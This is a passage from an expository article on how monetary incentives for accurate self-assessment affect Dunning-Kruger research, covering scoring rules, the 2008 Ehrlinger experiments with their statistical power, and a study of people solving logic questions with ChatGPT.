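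The mode has a drawback for research on the Dunning-Kruger effect, though, because beliefs tend to be lopsided near the ends of a scale. A strong student who thinks she may have a perfect score can be wrong in only one direction, so the score she thinks most likely will be above her mean, as in the example. For a very weak student, the most likely score will often be below the mean. Suppose a weak student holds the mirror image of the beliefs in the table, with 8 the most likely score and 12 the least likely. Her mean is 9.5, but an exact-match prize gives her a reason to say 8. If both students would have reported their means without payment, the prize raises the strong student's estimate by 1.5 and lowers the weak student's by 1.5. In a class of such students, the quartile gap would shrink by 3 questions, and it would look as if payment had made the weak students more honest.

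Unpaid people have no payment rule to guide which number they give, and some may well be reporting their most likely score already. The simplest precaution is to ask both groups the same question, such as "Which score do you think is most likely?", so that only the payment differs.

### Attitudes to risk

With a squared penalty paid in cash, reporting the mean is best only for people who care solely about their average earnings. If the woman in the example says 10.5 but actually scored 8, she keeps £3.75 of her £5. If she says 10, she earns 5 pence less on average but always keeps at least £4.20, which a cautious person might prefer.

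Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, removed this problem with a lottery. The computer squares the error and draws a random number. If the squared error is smaller than the random number, the participant wins a fixed prize, and otherwise she wins a smaller one or nothing. Since only two outcomes are possible, cautious people and gamblers alike should want the best chance of the bigger prize. (An exact-match prize and a band have the same advantage, because they also have only two outcomes.)

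Suppose the prize is £5 and the random number lies between 0 and 25. The woman in the example has a 93% chance of winning if she says 10.5, 92% if she says 10 or 11, and 84% if she says 12. The experimenter has to choose the range carefully. On a 20-question test the squared error can be as high as 400. If the random number can be that high too, her chance is 99.6% with an answer of 10.5 and 99.0% with an answer of 12, so overstating her score by 1.5 questions would cost her less than 3 pence on average. With the narrower range, anyone who is off by more than 5 is certain to lose, however far off she is, so people with very uncertain beliefs no longer have a clear reason to report their mean.

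### Vague rules and small prizes

Some experimenters announce only that accurate estimates will earn a bonus. The woman in the example could reasonably say anything from 10 to 12, depending on what she thinks "accurate" means. Contests are nearly as unclear. In a German memory experiment from 1987, the researchers told 40 people that the six with the most accurate predictions would win money. A near miss may earn nothing in such a contest, so participants have some reason to report their single most likely score, as with an exact-match prize.

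The size of the prize also matters. Suppose it is 50 pence, and careful thought would raise a participant's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. That thought is worth 5 pence to her, so if she values her time at £6 an hour, she should spend no more than 30 seconds on it. On a 20-question test, that is 1.5 seconds per question, which is hardly enough time to reread a logic problem, let alone check a chatbot's reasoning about it.

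Giving a dishonest estimate costs just as little. If a low scorer privately thinks she got 10 but says 14, her chance of an exact match might fall from 30% to 5%. With a prize of 50 pence, the more flattering number costs her 12.5 pence on average, and plenty of people would give that up without noticing.

People don't always do these sums, and even a token payment may persuade some of them that the experimenter cares about accuracy. But if a small prize changes nothing, that is weak evidence that people were unable to do better, while if it does change their estimates, the result is more impressive because the prize was small.

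### Failing on purpose

A larger prize for accurate estimates also tempts participants to control their scores, since that is the easiest way to predict them. Anyone can choose answers she knows are wrong, report a score of 0, and collect the full accuracy payment.

*Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) uses a well-known experiment on gender and competition to show how a bonus for accurate self-assessment could give people a reason to underperform. Participants solved arithmetic problems in groups of four, guessed how they ranked in their group, and got a bonus for a correct guess. In one condition, only the best performer in each group earned anything for the arithmetic. Someone with little hope of winning could improve her chance of the bonus by doing badly on purpose and guessing that she came last.

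The woman with a score between 8 and 12 has subtler options than failing the whole test. Suppose she is certain of 8 answers and unsure about the other 12. If she answers honestly and says 12, a £5 exact-match prize is worth £1.50 to her on average. If she deliberately answers the 12 hard questions wrong and says 8, she is sure of the £5. She loses 2.5 correct answers on average by doing this, so the experimenter would have to pay more than £1.40 per correct answer to make it unprofitable.

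The squared penalty gives her much less reason to cheat than the exact-match prize does. The exact-match prize pays nothing for near misses, so removing her uncertainty is worth far more under that rule. With the squared penalty, she starts with £5 and loses 20 pence times the squared error, which leaves her £4.65 on average if she is honest. Cheating gains her only 35 pence, so paying more than 14 pence per correct answer is enough to discourage it.

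Deliberate failure would especially damage a test of the unwillingness hypothesis. Participants who failed on purpose would be among the lowest scorers and would estimate their scores perfectly. Overestimation in the bottom quarter would therefore fall, as the hypothesis predicts, even if no genuinely weak participant had become more honest.

Memory researchers face the same problem when they ask people to predict what they will remember. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk*, describe someone who memorises the first six words of a list, predicts that she will recall exactly those six, and ignores the rest. To prevent this, they paid participants 5 cents for the first word they recalled, 6 cents for the second, 7 cents for the third, and so on. Each prediction could earn or lose at most 5 cents. A participant could therefore gain at most 10 cents by deliberately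 making a prediction of failure come true, less than the 11 cents or more she would earn for each recalled word from the seventh onward.

Paying more for correct answers is not the only solution. Pęski and Stewart asked which questions about a person's beliefs an experimenter can pay for without giving her any reason to change her answers on the test. For a test that pays a fixed amount per correct answer, they show that one can safely ask for her expected score. Their method adapts a procedure by the researchers Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which works like this:

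1. The participant reports the share of questions that she expects to have answered correctly.
2. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is no higher than her report, her actual score becomes her chance of winning a prize. With 10 correct answers out of 20, for example, the chance is 50%.
4. If the number is higher than her report, the number itself becomes her chance of winning.

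If a participant expects to have answered a share *m* correctly and reports *r*, her overall chance of winning is *rm* + (1 − *r*²)/2. This is largest when *r* equals *m*, so she does best by reporting honestly, which gives her a chance of (1 + *m*²)/2. A higher expected score always improves that chance. With an expected score of 10.5 out of 20, she has a 64% chance of winning the prize, and failing on purpose would reduce it to 50%.

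Asking people how likely they are to have passed the test is not safe in this way. Pęski and Stewart illustrate this with a contrived test that repeats one four-option question four times. A participant who doesn't know the answer can tick a different option each time, which guarantees exactly one correct answer. If the experimenter pays her for accurately estimating her chance of getting at least one right, she can then say she is certain and be correct. Someone who only wanted a good score would give her best answer all four times.

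Most participants probably never think of such tricks, but Bröder and colleagues point out that if even a few people used them, the group's self-assessments would look better than they are.

### Announcing the payment before or after the test

A much simpler way to stop people from failing on purpose is to not mention the accuracy payment until they have finished the task. By then their scores are fixed, so they can earn more only by giving a better estimate.

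How good this design is depends on the hypothesis. A late announcement is ideal for testing whether low scorers knowingly give flattering numbers, because they only have to change what they say. It also works fairly well for people who are indifferent, since they can still think back over the questions and count the ones they were unsure about.

But a payment announced after the test cannot change how closely people monitored themselves during it. Someone who pasted twenty problems into a chatbot and copied out the answers has little to look back on, however large the payment. Testing the inattention hypothesis therefore requires announcing the payment before the first question, which brings back the risk that people will fail on purpose. Announcing it early may also change the scores, for instance because people who check their work more carefully correct more mistakes. Researchers who do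 so need to compare the scores of paid and unpaid people before they compare the estimates.

Testing both early and late announcements of the payment would help explain any improvement in accuracy. If only the early announcement makes estimates more accurate, and scores stay the same, the improvement probably comes from people monitoring their performance during the test. If both announcements improve accuracy equally, people already had the information and needed a reason to report it.

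Pęski and Stewart mention two further limits of late announcements in a footnote. Late announcements are unlikely to work when the experimenter asks for several estimates, because participants will expect the later requests after the first. Pęski and Stewart would also consider the practice misleading if the design relied on participants believing they could maximise their earnings by thinking only about the test.

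### Confidence in single answers

A payment meant to improve metacognitive sensitivity has to depend on how accurate people's confidence is on each answer, rather than on whether their average confidence matches their overall score.

A bonus for matching average confidence to overall score gives nobody a reason to work out which answers are right. For example, three people might each get 12 of 20 questions right. The first says she is 60% confident in every answer. The second reports 90% confidence in her right answers and 15% in her wrong ones. The third reports 40% confidence in her right answers and 90% in her wrong ones. All three have an average confidence of 60% and a score of 60%, so all three would collect the full bonus.

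The obvious fix is to pick one question at random and pay for the confidence rating on it, but some rules that work for a total score, such as a penalty that rises linearly with the error, fail here. That penalty rewards people for reporting their median estimate. Since a single answer is either right or wrong, anyone who thinks her answer is probably right has a median of "right" and should claim 100% confidence. Healy's March 2026 lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, show that the best report under this rule is always 0 or 100%.

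Bröder and colleagues used a linear payment rule for single predictions. A participant gained 5 cents for a correct prediction of 100% or 0%, lost 5 cents for an incorrect one, and neither gained nor lost at 50%. Someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of recalling a word earns 0.2 cents on average by saying so and 1 cent by saying 100%. The rule encourages bold predictions, as Bröder and colleagues intended, but it also pays people to overstate their confidence about words they expect to recall.

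A squared penalty makes honest reporting the best strategy for single answers too, but it can also reward deliberate wrong answers. Under the lottery version, someone who is 50% sure of her answer and reports 50% confidence has a 75% chance of the prize. If she picks an option she knows is wrong and reports 0% confidence, she is certain to win. Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, doing this would lower her chance from 62.5% to 50%, so Pęski and Stewart recommend that procedure for questions of this kind.

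### The pleasure of betting on oneself

These calculations all assume that participants only want money. But psychologists have long suspected that people would rather bet on their own abilities than on a coin or a computer, even when the odds are the same. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) measures how much this preference distorts what people say about themselves.

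The experiment had 610 participants, recruited in Amsterdam and Munich. They first did a memory task in which strings of numbers flashed on a screen. They then saw three sample questions from a logic quiz and reported how likely they were to finish in the top half of those who took it. Finally, they took the quiz, which had twelve questions.

Half of the design was standard. The computer drew a random percentage. If it was no higher than the participant's report, she won a lottery ticket if she had finished in the top half. If it was higher, that percentage became her chance of winning the ticket. A higher report therefore made her winnings more likely to depend on her own performance rather than luck. Someone who cares only about money does best by reporting her true belief.

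In the other treatment, Benoît and colleagues replaced the purely random bet with one that also depended on the participant's success in a round of the memory task, and adjusted the odds so that it was worth the same amount of money. Participants would be betting on themselves whatever they reported, so they no longer had to exaggerate to do so.

Participants in the standard treatment gave themselves a 64.2% chance of finishing in the top half, on average, compared with 54.5% in the other treatment. Because the first figure is about 18% higher than the second, Benoît and colleagues estimate that people overstated their beliefs by 18%. In a group with realistic beliefs, the average should be 50%. Participants would therefore have appeared overconfident by 14.2 percentage points under the standard rule, but at least 9.7 of those points, or 68%, came from people reporting a higher chance than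 they believed they had.

These people were predicting their rank before a quiz, so the 18% doesn't directly apply to estimates of a score after a test. With an exact-match prize, every possible estimate is a bet on the person's own score, so nobody has to choose between betting on herself and betting on a random device. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure does require that choice, which is a disadvantage, although it is the best method for preventing deliberate failure.

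A second experiment by Benoît and colleagues may matter more for low scorers. In it, people liked betting that they had done well and disliked betting that they had done badly. Someone who estimates 6 out of 20 for an accuracy payment is in effect betting that she did badly, so she may be reluctant to give that estimate even when an honest estimate would pay more. If payment leaves low scorers' estimates unchanged, this reluctance is another explanation to rule out before concluding that they didn't know they had done badly.

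### Whether participants understand the rules

As economists have protected payment rules more carefully against risk aversion and cheating, the rules have become harder to explain. Since 2022, several groups have tested whether people respond to these rules as theory predicts. Most used induced beliefs, where the experimenter tells participants the probability of an event and then pays them for reporting it back. Participants have nothing to work out, so any other answer must come from the rule or from confusion.

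*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested Hossain and Okui's lottery on students in Pittsburgh. The students learned, for example, that the computer had an 8 in 10 chance of choosing a red urn, and then had to say how likely red was. All of them heard that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning $8. Students who also saw exactly how each answer affected their chances gave wrong answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who didn't see these numbers.

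A student who truthfully answers 80% has a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she answers 70%, these chances become 91% and 51%. Her overall chance falls from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue. People could still be tempted to answer 70% if they overlook those odds and see only a loss of 5 percentage points against a gain of 15, and the mistake would barely lower their chance of winning.

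Wrong answers tended to fall between the true probability and 50%. If a confusing payment rule pulls estimates of test scores towards the middle of the scale in the same way, low scorers will estimate too high and high scorers too low, and the quartile gap will grow. Researchers could then conclude that paying for accuracy had brought back the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though confusion about the rule had widened the gap.

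Healy's slides describe experiments with a colleague, Kagel, that did not reproduce this result. In one of them, students worked in pairs and had to agree on each answer in a chat window, so that the researchers could read their reasons. Only two of the roughly 60 pairs who used the lottery rule moved away from the belief they had stated. Ten others played with the numbers to see which answer gave better odds. Pairs mostly did this when they had no idea what the answer was. Participants typed their answers in these experiments, and Healy suspects that the clickable slider in the Pittsburgh study encouraged inexact ones.

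Healy and Kagel also report preliminary results for the straight-line rule, which rewards answers of 0 or 100%. Only one of more than 30 people mentioned this incentive in the chat, and that person's partner dismissed the idea. Participants who overlook such a large incentive to give extreme answers are unlikely to work out the finer points of a squared penalty. They seem to answer honestly because they are instructed to, or because it is easiest.

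Complicated rules have looked less promising in online studies. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon compared the lottery rule and a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure with a flat fee. The flat fee took the least time, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak version was the hardest to understand, and average accuracy for induced beliefs was no different. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) later found, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, that the lottery rule led to larger errors than simply asking people. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak version also reduced accuracy, but by less. People who were good with probabilities did better than others under that version, but not under the lottery rule.

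But people who only have to repeat a number can hardly improve their answers by thinking, so these studies are better at detecting whether a payment rule does harm than whether it helps. Where an answer takes effort, payment sometimes helps. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) found that paying people for accurate inflation forecasts made them work harder and reduced their upward bias by 3.4 percentage points. Healy similarly interprets his results with Kagel to mean that details of the rule get in the way on easy questions and may help people concentrate on hard ones. Estimating one's own test score is closer to a hard question.

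The formula can stay off the screen as long as participants know what number to give, how much they can win, and that their honest best guess gives them the best chance of winning. Danz and colleagues told their students they could ask for the details of the formula at the end, and only one of the 60 students who weren't shown the numbers asked.

### A checklist

These questions help in judging an accuracy payment:

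1. Which number earns the most: the most likely score, the centre of a band, the median or the mean? Did the experimenter ask unpaid people for the same number?
2. How much money does a careless or flattering estimate cost, and is that enough to pay for the thought that a better one takes?
3. Could anyone earn more by answering badly on purpose, and did paid people score lower than unpaid people?
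4. Did people hear about the payment early enough to change the behaviour that the hypothesis is about?
5. If the study draws conclusions about confidence in single answers, did the payment depend on single answers?
6. Does a higher estimate give people more of a chance to bet on themselves, or a low one force them to bet on having done badly?
7. Did the researchers check that people understood how to earn the money?

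## Comparing paid with unpaid estimates: the experiments of 2008

The most direct tests of the unwillingness hypothesis are three experiments that Ehrlinger and colleagues published in 2008, as Studies 3, 4 and 5 of a longer paper. In each, all participants took the same test and then estimated how they had done, but only some, chosen at random, had an extra incentive to be accurate. Two offered money, and the third threatened an interview with a professor.

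The incentive was assigned at random, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled and equally vain. If the unwillingness hypothesis were correct, low scorers with an incentive should have given lower estimates than low scorers without one.

In each experiment, the researchers tested for a main effect, meaning that the incentive changed people's estimates overall, and for an interaction, meaning that it changed low and high scorers' estimates by different amounts. The unwillingness hypothesis is mostly about the interaction. A positive interaction coefficient (b) means that the incentive shrank the Dunning-Kruger effect, and a negative one means that the effect grew.

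### Five dollars at a gun club

For Study 3, the researchers went to a trap and skeet competition, where contestants shoot at clay targets, and paid 46 people $5 each to take a ten-question quiz on guns. One question was what to do when a cartridge fails to fire immediately. Nearly all the participants owned a gun, 89% had taken a course in firearm safety, and they had handled firearms for an average of 34.5 years.

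Contestants chose one of four answers to each question and rated their confidence in it, from 25% for a pure guess to 100%. Before the quiz, the researchers promised each person in one group another $5 if their average confidence came within 5 percentage points of their score, so someone who got seven questions right needed an average between 65% and 75%. After the quiz, all contestants estimated how many questions they had got right and where they would rank among 100 people at the event.

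On average, contestants thought they had answered two more questions correctly than they had, and their confidence in single answers was 28 points too high. The bonus had no significant main effect on confidence. The interaction between bonus and score tended in the opposite direction to what the unwillingness hypothesis predicts (b = −.31, p < .10), with paid low scorers more overconfident than unpaid ones. The interaction was in the same direction for estimates of the number correct, but not significant. For estimates of rank, it was significant (b = −.37, p < .05).

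The worst performers appeared to rank themselves even higher when they were offered money to be accurate, but the bonus did not depend on rank. Ehrlinger and colleagues also advise caution about this measure because some contestants seem to have misunderstood it. Of three people who thought they had got nine out of ten right, two ranked themselves 1st and 10th, and the third wrote 94, probably meaning that he or she had beaten most of the others.

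Confusion of this kind can greatly distort the average of a small group. The lowest quarter had eight people, so perhaps four were in the paid group. If one of those four wrote 94 instead of 7, their average would move by about 22 places.

The size of the low scorers' error is uncertain. The published table lists their average score as 7% and their average estimate as 37.5%, but random guessing would have given them 25%, and the scores on the graph start at about four out of ten. Most likely someone swapped the two figures, and the low scorers averaged 3.75 correct answers out of ten but estimated 7.

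Money was also a weak incentive here. Criticizing an earlier draft of the paper in *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?*, Krajč and Ortmann (2007) argued that the expected value of the bonus may have been too low to motivate anyone. As a rough check, the published figures give a standard deviation of about 16 points for contestants' errors in average confidence. If the errors followed a bell curve, a person with the typical 28 points of overconfidence had about a 6% chance of the bonus. Eliminating that overconfidence would have raised her chance to about 24%, adding 90 cents to her expected winnings.

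The researchers told both paid and unpaid contestants that they cared about accurate confidence, not high scores. The comparison therefore shows only any effect of paying an extra 90 cents or so.

### A hundred dollars for an exact estimate

In Study 4, Ehrlinger and colleagues gave 57 undergraduates a 20-question test of logical reasoning, the kind of material on which Kruger and Dunning first found the effect. After the test, but before the students estimated their scores, the researchers offered some of them $100 for naming their exact score and a smaller prize for coming within 5%, or one question. (The smaller prize is $30 in the paper's description of the method and $25 in its results.) To convince students that the offer was real, the experimenter showed them a small pile of hundred-dollar bills.

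The late announcement kept students from failing on purpose, and it suits a test of the unwillingness hypothesis.

The familiar pattern appeared:

| | Students | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest quarter** | 16 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 3.7 |
| **Middle half** | 32 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 0.8 |
| **Highest quarter** | 9 | 14.9 | 14.3 | −0.5 |

Offering money had no significant main effect on students' estimates of their score (b = −.18) or rank (b = −.09). The interaction between the offer and skill was not significant for either estimate (b = −.14 for scores and −.04 for ranks). No student won the $100, and only two won the smaller prize.

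The prize was large enough to matter to someone who knew she had done badly. By a similar calculation to the one above, a typical low scorer had about a 6% chance of naming her exact score and a 13% chance of missing it by one. Lowering her estimate by four questions would have raised these chances to about 12% and 23%. Counting the smaller prize of $30 for missing by one, she would have gained nearly $9 on average just by writing down a different number. Krajč and Ortmann raised their expected-value objection to this experiment too, but it is much less persuasive here.

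The shortage of winners also counts against the idea that students knew their scores but did not reveal them, since paid students who knew their scores would have won a good deal of money. Given the spread of their errors, about three of the 28 or so paid students should have guessed their exact score by luck, and about six more should have missed it by one. It is unclear why so few did.

Still, the unwillingness hypothesis requires only that low scorers had a fair idea that 12 was too high, not that they knew their exact scores. A student who privately thought she had got 8 or 9, but really had 6, could have given a candid estimate for the sake of the money and won nothing. The number of prizes therefore can't show whether students like her became more candid. That requires comparing paid and unpaid estimates.

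### An interview with a professor

Study 5 replaced money with social pressure. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments as reason to expect that this might work. In some, students were less overconfident about quiz answers they expected to discuss with their peers. In others, people gave less flattering self-evaluations when they had to account for them.

Forty-two undergraduates answered ten questions from a preparation guide for the law school admission test. Some learned beforehand that a supervising professor would interview each of them for five to ten minutes about the reasons for their answers. The consent form also mentioned the interview and included a request for permission to record it.

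The lowest quarter thought they had answered 6.6 questions correctly but had actually answered 5.0, while the highest quarter thought they had answered 7.5 correctly and had actually answered 9.1. Students who expected an interview were more confident about their scores (b = .38) and somewhat more confident about their ranks. The interaction was significant for rank (b = −.38, p < .05), and again it was the low scorers whose estimates became more inflated. For the number of correct answers, the interaction had the same sign but was not significant (b = −.19).

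This experiment is the least informative of the three about the unwillingness hypothesis. Ehrlinger and colleagues describe it as making people accountable for their self-assessments, but the professor was going to ask students about their answers, not their estimates, so each student had to prepare a defence of her reasoning. Thinking up reasons for an answer could easily make it look better to her, especially if it was wrong and she had not noticed. She might also have been reluctant to tell the researchers that she had done badly just before she had to explain herself to one of them.

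The students also heard about the interview before the test, which could have changed how they worked and what they scored. Ehrlinger and colleagues report no comparison of the two groups' scores.

### How large an effect could the $100 experiment have missed?

Study 4 is the strongest of the three experiments, so the case against the unwillingness hypothesis depends heavily on how its nonsignificant results are interpreted. Ehrlinger and colleagues concluded that poor performers' overconfidence does not come from a wish to save face overriding an ability to judge themselves accurately. Dunning went further in a later review, *Dunning Kruger Effect*, writing that ample incentives do "nothing to enhance the truthfulness" of people's self-assessments.

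A nonsignificant result means only that the difference between the groups was small compared with the differences that chance produces in samples of that size. It doesn't show that there was no effect, though psychologists often read it that way. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021 that discussed a nonsignificant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles treated the finding as a sign that no effect existed, and that only 4% to 8% openly raised the possibility that the researchers had missed a real effect.

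The published figures are enough to work out roughly what Study 4 could have found. Students overestimated their scores by 1.42 questions on average, and the accompanying test statistic of 3.11 implies that individual errors had a standard deviation of about 3.4 questions. If half of the 57 students were paid, the standard error of the difference between the two groups was

2 × 3.4 / √57 ≈ 0.9 questions

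Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that an effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. Here that is about 2.6 questions, or about 2.3 if the analysis accounts for differences between the quarters, as the researchers' did. So payment could have eliminated an average overestimation of 1.4 questions, and the experiment would probably not have detected the change.

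The table gives similar estimates for the lowest quarter and the quartile gap. It is based on the assumption that half the students in each quarter were paid, and the sizes in the second column are averages over paid and unpaid students.

| What payment might remove | Its size, in questions | Change needed for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average overestimation** | 1.4 | 2.6 | 35–40% |
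| **Overestimation in the lowest quarter** | 3.7 | 4.6 | 55–60% |
| **Quartile gap** | 4.3 | About 7 | About 40% |

In every row, the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect is larger than the whole error that payment was supposed to reduce. If payment had halved overestimation in the lowest quarter, which would be an important finding, a comparison of eight paid students with eight unpaid ones would have detected it about one time in five.

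Estimating an interaction usually takes more people than estimating a main effect, because an interaction compares two differences, each with its own error. Gelman's factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The unwillingness hypothesis predicts a relatively larger interaction, since payment should change low scorers' estimates a lot and high scorers' hardly at all. The interaction and the main effect would then need the same sample size by Gelman's arithmetic, which is more favourable to Ehrlinger and colleagues, but 57 students were too few even for the main effect.

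The results also look less like "nothing" when converted into numbers of questions. If the coefficients have the same meaning as in Study 5, where a positive sign meant higher estimates under the incentive, then paid students' estimates in Study 4 were a little more than one question lower than unpaid students' estimates. Paid students would have overestimated by just under 1 question, compared with about 2 for the others. This difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 3 questions to a rise of about half a question. But if a larger experiment found that payment cut overestimation in half, that would be a substantial effect.

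#### Quarters built on noisy scores

Another difficulty is that the researchers sorted people into quarters by their scores on a single short test, which had ten questions in two of the experiments and 20 in the other. Some people in the lowest quarter were surely average students who had bad luck with their guesses, and they could not have known this however much they were paid.

Suppose that five of the 16 students in Study 4's lowest quarter belong in this group, and that payment makes the other 11 completely accurate. If all 16 would otherwise overestimate by the same amount, average overestimation in the quarter falls by only about two-thirds, which makes an already hard-to-detect effect even harder to detect. Ehrlinger and colleagues corrected for unreliable scores in Studies 1 and 2, which had no incentives, but report no such correction for the three experiments with incentives.

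Using quarters instead of scores also throws away information. The analysis treats the best and worst students in the lowest quarter as equally skilled, but puts a student who scored one point more than the best of them in a different category.

### What the three experiments say together

There is a better argument against the unwillingness hypothesis than the absence of significant effects. The three experiments produced seven interaction coefficients between them, and the hypothesis predicts that they should be positive. All seven are negative:

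| | Confidence in answers | Number correct | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 3** ($5) | −.31 | −.21 | −.37* |
| **Study 4** ($100) | not reported | −.14 | −.04 |
| **Study 5** (interview) | not reported | −.19 | −.38* |

\* p < .05

The same people supplied two or three of the numbers in each row, so the seven numbers are not independent evidence. Combining the three groups on a single measure is fairer. For the number of correct answers, which matters most for overestimation, the average coefficient is about −.18, with a standard error of about .09. Given these figures, an interaction of any size in the hypothesized direction would be surprising.

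The results for Study 4 probably contain a misprint. Ehrlinger and colleagues give both the coefficient and its test statistic as −.14, but they can't both be right. Judging by the other results, a coefficient of −.14 would go with a statistic of about −1, and a statistic of −.14 with a coefficient of about −.02. If the coefficient is wrong, the average becomes about −.13, which still makes a positive interaction unlikely.

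The argument is weaker still without the interview, which was not really an incentive to estimate accurately. With only the two paid experiments, and on the less favourable reading of the misprint, payment could have reduced the quartile gap by as much as two-fifths. The figures are still hard to reconcile with payment removing the gap altogether. This is a rough calculation across different tests and prizes, but it uses the evidence better than three separate results of "not significant".

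If the rule in Study 4 had any effect, it should also have favored the hypothesis, because an exact-match prize can shrink the quartile gap even if nobody becomes more honest. However, there is no sign that the rule shrank the gap.

These experiments don't show that paying low scorers makes them more overconfident. The two significant results concern rank, which nobody was paid to estimate. One of them rests on a question that contestants misread, and the other comes from an interview about something else. When a study has little chance of detecting a real effect, significant results also tend to exaggerate its size. In Gelman's example, a study with a 10% chance of detecting the effect produces significant estimates that average more than three times the true value. Whether payment raises confidence in larger samples is a question for later experiments.

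#### What remains of the unwillingness hypothesis

The strong form of the hypothesis attributes all of low scorers' overestimation to unwillingness to answer honestly. In Study 4, participants stood to lose a fair amount of money by answering dishonestly, yet low scorers still did not bring their estimates noticeably closer to the truth than other people did. The strong form is therefore probably false, at least for American undergraduates taking logic tests.

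Dunning also cites an experiment by Ferraro in which students could buy insurance before their final exam. One policy deducted 10 exam points and returned 20 if the student finished in the bottom half of the class. Another deducted 4 points and returned 8 if the student finished between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The first should have been more popular, since twice as many students could profit from it and the profit was larger. Instead, twice as many students bought the second, and over 80% of those buyers finished in the bottom half. They gave up exam points based on inflated self-assessments, which suggests that they believed them. However, the experiment concerns rank rather than score, and some students may have avoided the first policy because they disliked betting on their own failure.

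None of the three experiments was large enough to rule out a weaker form of the hypothesis. Low scorers may overestimate their scores even when paid, but add another question or two when unpaid, out of vanity or because they do not think very hard.

The results also do not show that low scorers misjudge themselves because they lack the skill to recognise errors. Krajč and Ortmann offer a model that assumes neither vanity nor a special lack of insight among the unskilled, because everyone perceives their own ability with the same random error. They argue that students at a selective university like Cornell cluster near the bottom of the range of ability found there, and that generous grades make it hard for them to tell where they stand. In their example with four levels of skill, people at the lowest level can misjudge themselves only upwards, so they overrate themselves by about 0.7 of a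 level on average. The model is mainly about rank, but like the dual-burden account, it predicts that payment will not help.

A larger experiment could at least show how much of the effect comes from students' unwillingness to assess themselves accurately. If errors varied as much as they did in Study 4, the experiment would need around 550 students to have an 80% chance of detecting that payment had halved the quartile gap. That is nearly ten times as many students as Ehrlinger and colleagues tested.

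## Testing payment when people reason with AI

Fernandes and colleagues promised 452 people money for accurate estimates of their own scores, about eight times as many people as took the $100 experiment's logic test in 2008. Slightly more than half solved the questions with ChatGPT, and the rest worked alone. According to the researchers' statistical model, the Dunning-Kruger effect was present among the people who worked alone and absent among the ChatGPT users, so payment had not brought it back. By a simpler measure, however, ChatGPT users showed the effect with or without the promise of money, because the lowest scorers still overestimated their scores more than the highest scorers did.

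The detailed figures come from the 2025 preprint. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, summarises the version in *Computers in Human Behavior* and gives the same sample sizes and main results. In the first experiment, ChatGPT users scored about 3 points higher than people without it and overestimated their own performance by about 4 points.

### ChatGPT users without payment

For the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside the questions. A button copied each question so people could paste it into the chat, and everyone had to send the chatbot at least one message per question.

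The 246 people in the analysis averaged 12.98 correct answers but, on average, estimated that they had 16.50. In a study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people answered the same questions without AI and averaged 9.45. ChatGPT therefore seems to have helped a good deal, although its users did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65 over 100 runs.

People seem to have learned little from the test about how they were doing. Before seeing any of the 20 questions, they predicted on average that they would get 15.96 right with the chatbot's help. After the test, their average estimate had changed by only half a question. The lowest scorers had predicted 1.3 fewer correct answers than the highest scorers. This gap was 2.3 in the estimates made after the test, so more than half of it had existed before anyone answered a question.

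They also thought that ChatGPT would have got nearly 18 questions right on its own, about four more than it actually did. (The spread of these answers suggests that a few people typed numbers above 20, so the true average belief was probably a little lower.) Their estimates of their own scores may largely reflect this inflated opinion of the chatbot.

Fernandes and colleagues asked people to describe how they had used the AI. Besides the 145 who relied on it heavily, 31 described it as a partner, and 53 used it only to check answers they had worked out themselves. In the published table, these 53 judged themselves least accurately, with an average score of 10.5 and an average estimate of 16.0. If inattention inflates people's estimates, they should have been the most accurate.

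That row must contain a mistake, because 53 people with whole-number scores cannot average 10.5 (their total would be 556.5). The average in the row below, 13.302, is possible for 53 people with 705 correct answers in total, so the two rows are probably swapped. If so, the checkers overestimated by 3.0 questions, compared with 3.8 for the people who relied heavily on the chatbot and 5.1 for those who called it a partner. This order fits the inattention hypothesis, though the difference between 3.0 and 3.8 could easily be due to chance.

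For the ChatGPT users, the model's estimated bias parameter (b) was 0.45 and its noise parameter (σ) was 1.01, with a 95% interval for σ of 0.84 to 1.19, which includes 1. For the earlier sample without AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. Under the rule Fernandes and colleagues used, the Dunning-Kruger effect requires a σ above 1, so they concluded that it was present only in the sample without AI.

### The same test with a promise of money

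In the second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues told all participants, whether or not they used ChatGPT, that they would earn a bonus if their estimates closely matched their scores. They said this before participants took the test, which is necessary for testing the inattention hypothesis, and asked a multiple-choice question to check that participants understood how to earn the bonus. Afterwards, the researchers paid everyone the full 50 pence, however accurate their estimates were.

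The table compares both experiments. The slopes of estimates on scores are calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations.

| | ChatGPT, unpaid | ChatGPT, paid | No AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People analysed** | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| **Average score** | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| **Average estimate** | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| **Average overestimation** | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| **Bias (b)** | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
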